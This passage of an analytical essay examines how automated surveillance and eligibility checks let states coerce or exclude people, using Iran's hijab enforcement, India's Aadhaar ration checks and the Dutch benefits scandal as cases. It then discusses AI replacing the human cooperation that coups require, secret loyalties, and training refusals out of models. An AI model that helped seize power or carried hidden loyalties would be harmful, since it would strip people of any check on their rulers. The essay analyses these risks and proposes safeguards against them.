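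Much of the system needs no advanced AI. The UN Human Rights Council's *Report of the Independent International Fact-Finding Mission* (2025) describes Nazer, a phone app that lets police and approved members of the public report a car's number plate. The app immediately alerts the police and texts the owner. In September 2024 the government extended it to taxis, ambulances and public transport. The report also describes drones that look for unveiled women and, reportedly, facial recognition at the gate of a Tehran university. According to the Stimson Center's *Resisting Iran's High-Tech War on Women*, experts disagree about whether the government was already using facial recognition during the 2022 protests, but its use has clearly spread since.

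Women who complied could often recover what they had lost. Some owners got their cars back after 15 to 30 days if they paid fees and signed a pledge to veil, as Hürriyet Daily News' *Iran subjecting women to 'draconian' surveillance on hijab rule* reports. NIAC's *SMS Hijab Policing Escalates in Iran* quotes a message telling an owner that six months without an offence had cleared her record. The authorities also texted the fathers, brothers and husbands of unveiled women.

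The government has treated some of its critics similarly. In June 2025 it deactivated the SIM cards of journalists and human rights defenders without a court order, which cut them off from banking and education as well as phone calls. The UN Human Rights Council found that to get their service back, they had to delete posts and publish praise for the government, close their accounts, or both.

Iran publishes no error rate for its veiling warnings, but some have gone to men. Sinaiee's *Iran's Police Sends ‘Hijab Warning’ Text Messages To Men* reports that Mohammad-Ali Abtahi, a cleric and former vice-president, said he received one after driving alone. A long-haired man told the BBC the same thing, in a report carried by MyJoyOnline. More accurate cameras would prevent these mistakes and would also catch more unveiled women.

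Cheap detection has not been enough to keep the headscarf rule in force. In April 2025 Iran International, an opposition news outlet, quoted a claim that the text messages worked "without causing social tension". But DW's *Iranian women unveiled* (2025) reports that after Iran's war with Israel that June, the messages stopped and the morality police disappeared from the streets. By September 2026 Iran was also at war with the United States, and hard-liners were demanding a crackdown on unveiled women. The Korea Times' *Iran hesitates to enforce headscarf rules amid war, economic pressures* (2026) reports that top leaders held back because they feared unrest. Gholam Ali Haddad Adel, the supreme leader's father-in-law, said, "We can't enter into that front as we ought to because of wartime conditions."

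These leaders are willing to use violence, since their security forces had killed thousands of protesters in January. But they apparently cared less about headscarves than about surviving the war. In the table's terms, software had made it easier to monitor women, but resistance was still a heavy burden on the state.

Enforcement has continued where officials or business owners can check women at the door. In June 2026 RFE/RL's *Where Did Iran's Hijab Police Go?* found that the rule still applied in government offices, and Energy Daily reports that women often need a headscarf to enter a bank. The authorities closed at least seven Tehran cafes and restaurants in one day in July, according to CP24's *Iranian women defy efforts by hardliners to enforce wearing of hijab* (2026). The Jerusalem Post's *Iran tightens monitoring of hijab compliance, social media in Tehran court* describes a new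 court for "moral security" and the return of the morality police. On 10 November the judiciary announced several arrests on a popular Tehran street where the authorities had already closed bookshops and cafes, according to Iran International's *Iran arrests several in hijab crackdown on popular Tehran street* (2026). The government may therefore be growing bolder, though the war is not over.

### Exclusion by mistake

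Automated checks can also deny food to people the government means to feed. India sells subsidized grain to poor households through licensed shops, and some shop owners used to divert the grain and sell it elsewhere. To stop this, the state of Jharkhand made customers prove their identity, usually with a fingerprint matched to the national ID system, Aadhaar. In *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs*, Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2025) randomized which of 132 sub-districts, with about 15 million recipients in total, introduced the check first.

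The fingerprint check alone did not measurably reduce theft. Households that had not yet linked an ID number to their ration card, nearly a quarter of the total, lost about a tenth of their benefits. The state then used the machines' sales records to work out how much grain each shop should still have, and cut new deliveries by that amount. Theft fell, but many shopkeepers no longer had that grain, so they passed the shortage on to their customers. During the reforms, 1.5 to 2 million legitimate recipients lost access to benefits at some point.

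Jharkhand was also cancelling ration cards it believed belonged to nobody. The Wire, an Indian news site, reports that close to 88% of the cancelled cards in a sample belonged to genuine households. In September 2017 an eleven-year-old girl, Santoshi Kumari, died after the state cancelled her family's card. Her family said she had starved, while officials blamed malaria.

Economists disagree about whether the reforms achieved anything. The cuts in deliveries reduced theft, but the state abandoned them within months, after complaints. For that reason, *Balancing corruption and exclusion*, by Drèze and co-authors, calls the result "pain without gain". Muralidharan and colleagues defend their more mixed verdict. The state's quick reversal suggests that it had not meant to deprive people of food.

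The Dutch childcare benefits scandal is harder to explain as error alone. The Dutch state pays part of working parents' childcare costs, and between 2005 and 2019 its tax authority wrongly accused about 26,000 parents of fraud. Officials often demanded a whole year's benefit back over a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution, and some families owed tens of thousands of euros. From 2013, officials used a self-learning model to help choose which claims to check. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that the model used foreign nationality as a risk factor and that officials received no explanation for a high score.

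The model only selected claims for review, and the repayment rule caused most of the harm. The country's highest administrative court accepted that rule until October 2019, so parents who appealed usually lost. Politicians had demanded a tougher approach after a gang claimed benefits for people it had brought from Bulgaria, and the authority's anti-fraud work was supposed to pay for itself. This gave officials a reason to recover money from honest parents as well as dishonest ones.

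Senior officials also had a chance to correct the mistake. In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax authority, advised that it had wronged a group of parents and should compensate them, but managers set her memo aside. From then on their conduct was closer to what Marcus calls recklessness than to error. The cabinet resigned over the scandal in January 2021, and the next government acknowledged institutional racism at the tax authority.

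Muralidharan and colleagues recommend that Indian programmes keep a way to collect benefits offline when the technology fails, and use ID checks to make things easier for recipients rather than to save money. An offline option would help a villager whose fingerprint the machine can't read, but not someone the government wanted to exclude, because the government could remove that option.

### When rulers no longer need people

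Rulers have often had to compromise because they depended on other people's work. In March 1920 right-wing soldiers seized Berlin and installed Wolfgang Kapp as chancellor. Civil servants ignored his orders, the central bank refused him money and workers went on a general strike. He gave up after four days. Dependence can also lead rulers to relax a doctrine, as when the Taliban exempted female health workers from their ban on women's employment.

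Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could replace the soldiers and officials whose cooperation anyone seizing power has needed until now. A ruler with such AI could also do without taxpayers. Some people think democracy exists mainly because states needed skilled workers and large armies, and that it would end once states no longer needed them.

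Norway, a common counterexample, remained democratic and generous after it became rich from oil, but it was a prosperous democracy before it found oil, and most Norwegians still work and pay taxes. The change would also take time. Until robots can repair power stations and make computer chips, a ruler will need the people who do, although they may be few enough for him to pay them well and neglect everyone else.

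Rivals might still restrain a ruler who did not need his people. If he mistreated a group, its members might support a competitor, but this would matter only if their support was still worth having. Rivalry can also make a ruler more suspicious of his own people. In August 2026 Ahmad Alamolhoda, a senior Iranian cleric, described unveiled women as a force that the United States could use against Iran.

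Foreign pressure has often worked through the population too. If American sanctions affected Iran's compulsory veiling policy at all, they did so by making an uprising more likely, not by persuading its leaders that veiling should be voluntary. That effect would disappear if machines could put down any uprising. Foreign states could still threaten war or withhold something the ruler needed, unless his machines made him self-sufficient.

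Many rulers want people to admire them, and they could still want this however much work is automated. Rulers who wanted sincere admiration would have a reason to be generous. But the Iranian officials who made critics publish praise in return for a phone connection were apparently satisfied with forced praise. A ruler may also care only about the approval of people who share his doctrine.

AI systems might refuse some orders, as Parrish did. In its January 2026 constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic instructs them not to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* explains that obedience alone would be no protection, because an AI that faithfully did what Stalin wanted would make his rule worse. But a controller with full access to a model could try to train the refusals out of it. A rule against firing on a crowd is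 also easier to specify than a rule against removing a name from a list of recipients, because removing a name is often lawful and reasonable.

### Safeguards and the motives they address

An unconditional legal entitlement works best with a thrifty or indifferent controller, because officials pay everyone without deciding who deserves it. It also gives a prejudiced clerk less chance to interfere. But whoever controls the law can change it. Alaska has paid nearly all its residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker cut the payment by about half to save money, and the state's supreme court ruled that he could.

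Paternalists lose much of their leverage if recipients own assets, since they can't attach conditions to income that isn't theirs to give. This protection lasts only while the state respects property rights. Many of the women whose cars the Iranian police confiscated legally owned them. Shares in an AI company would be even easier to take, because they are entries in a register. A household with its own solar panels and robots would be safer, as long as the manufacturer couldn't switch them off remotely.

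If only some controllers dislike a person, that person would be better off with several independent providers, because one might give what another refused or set milder conditions. The providers would have to be independent in practice. Critics in Iran had separate banks, schools and phone companies, but each critic reached all of them through a single SIM card.

The right to leave could protect people from any hostile motive, including a wish to see them suffer, if they had somewhere to go. In July 1938, when the Nazi government still wanted Jews to emigrate, delegates from 32 countries met at Évian in France to discuss refugees. Nearly all of those countries declined to admit many more refugees. A right to leave is worth little unless someone else has a duty to let people in, and automated borders would make it cheaper to keep people in and to keep them out.

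Bargains between people with different values may satisfy a maximizer but are less likely to work with fanatics. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* points out that fanatics tend to see compromise as a betrayal of sacred values and may use hostile tactics when they do negotiate.

All these arrangements fail against a controller whom no court, army or rival can stop, because he can revoke the entitlement, seize the assets, shut down other providers, close the border or break the bargain. Barriers to AI-assisted seizures of power are meant to keep anyone from reaching that position, whatever his motives. *AI-Enabled Coups* recommends testing AI systems for secret loyalties, giving several parties access to the most powerful ones, and requiring military AI to obey the law. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* adds controls on computing power and better security against theft,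 to make advanced AI harder for fanatics to obtain, and suggests training AI systems to be wise and benevolent. It argues that such measures will probably achieve more than general efforts to strengthen democracy, but recommends both.

These barriers would not stop a government that won power lawfully and withheld benefits by ordinary legislation. Jharkhand's ministers, the Dutch cabinet and the members of Congress who attached work requirements to Medicaid all held office legally. Voters can still remove governments like these, which is a reason to settle entitlements and ownership while voters have that power.
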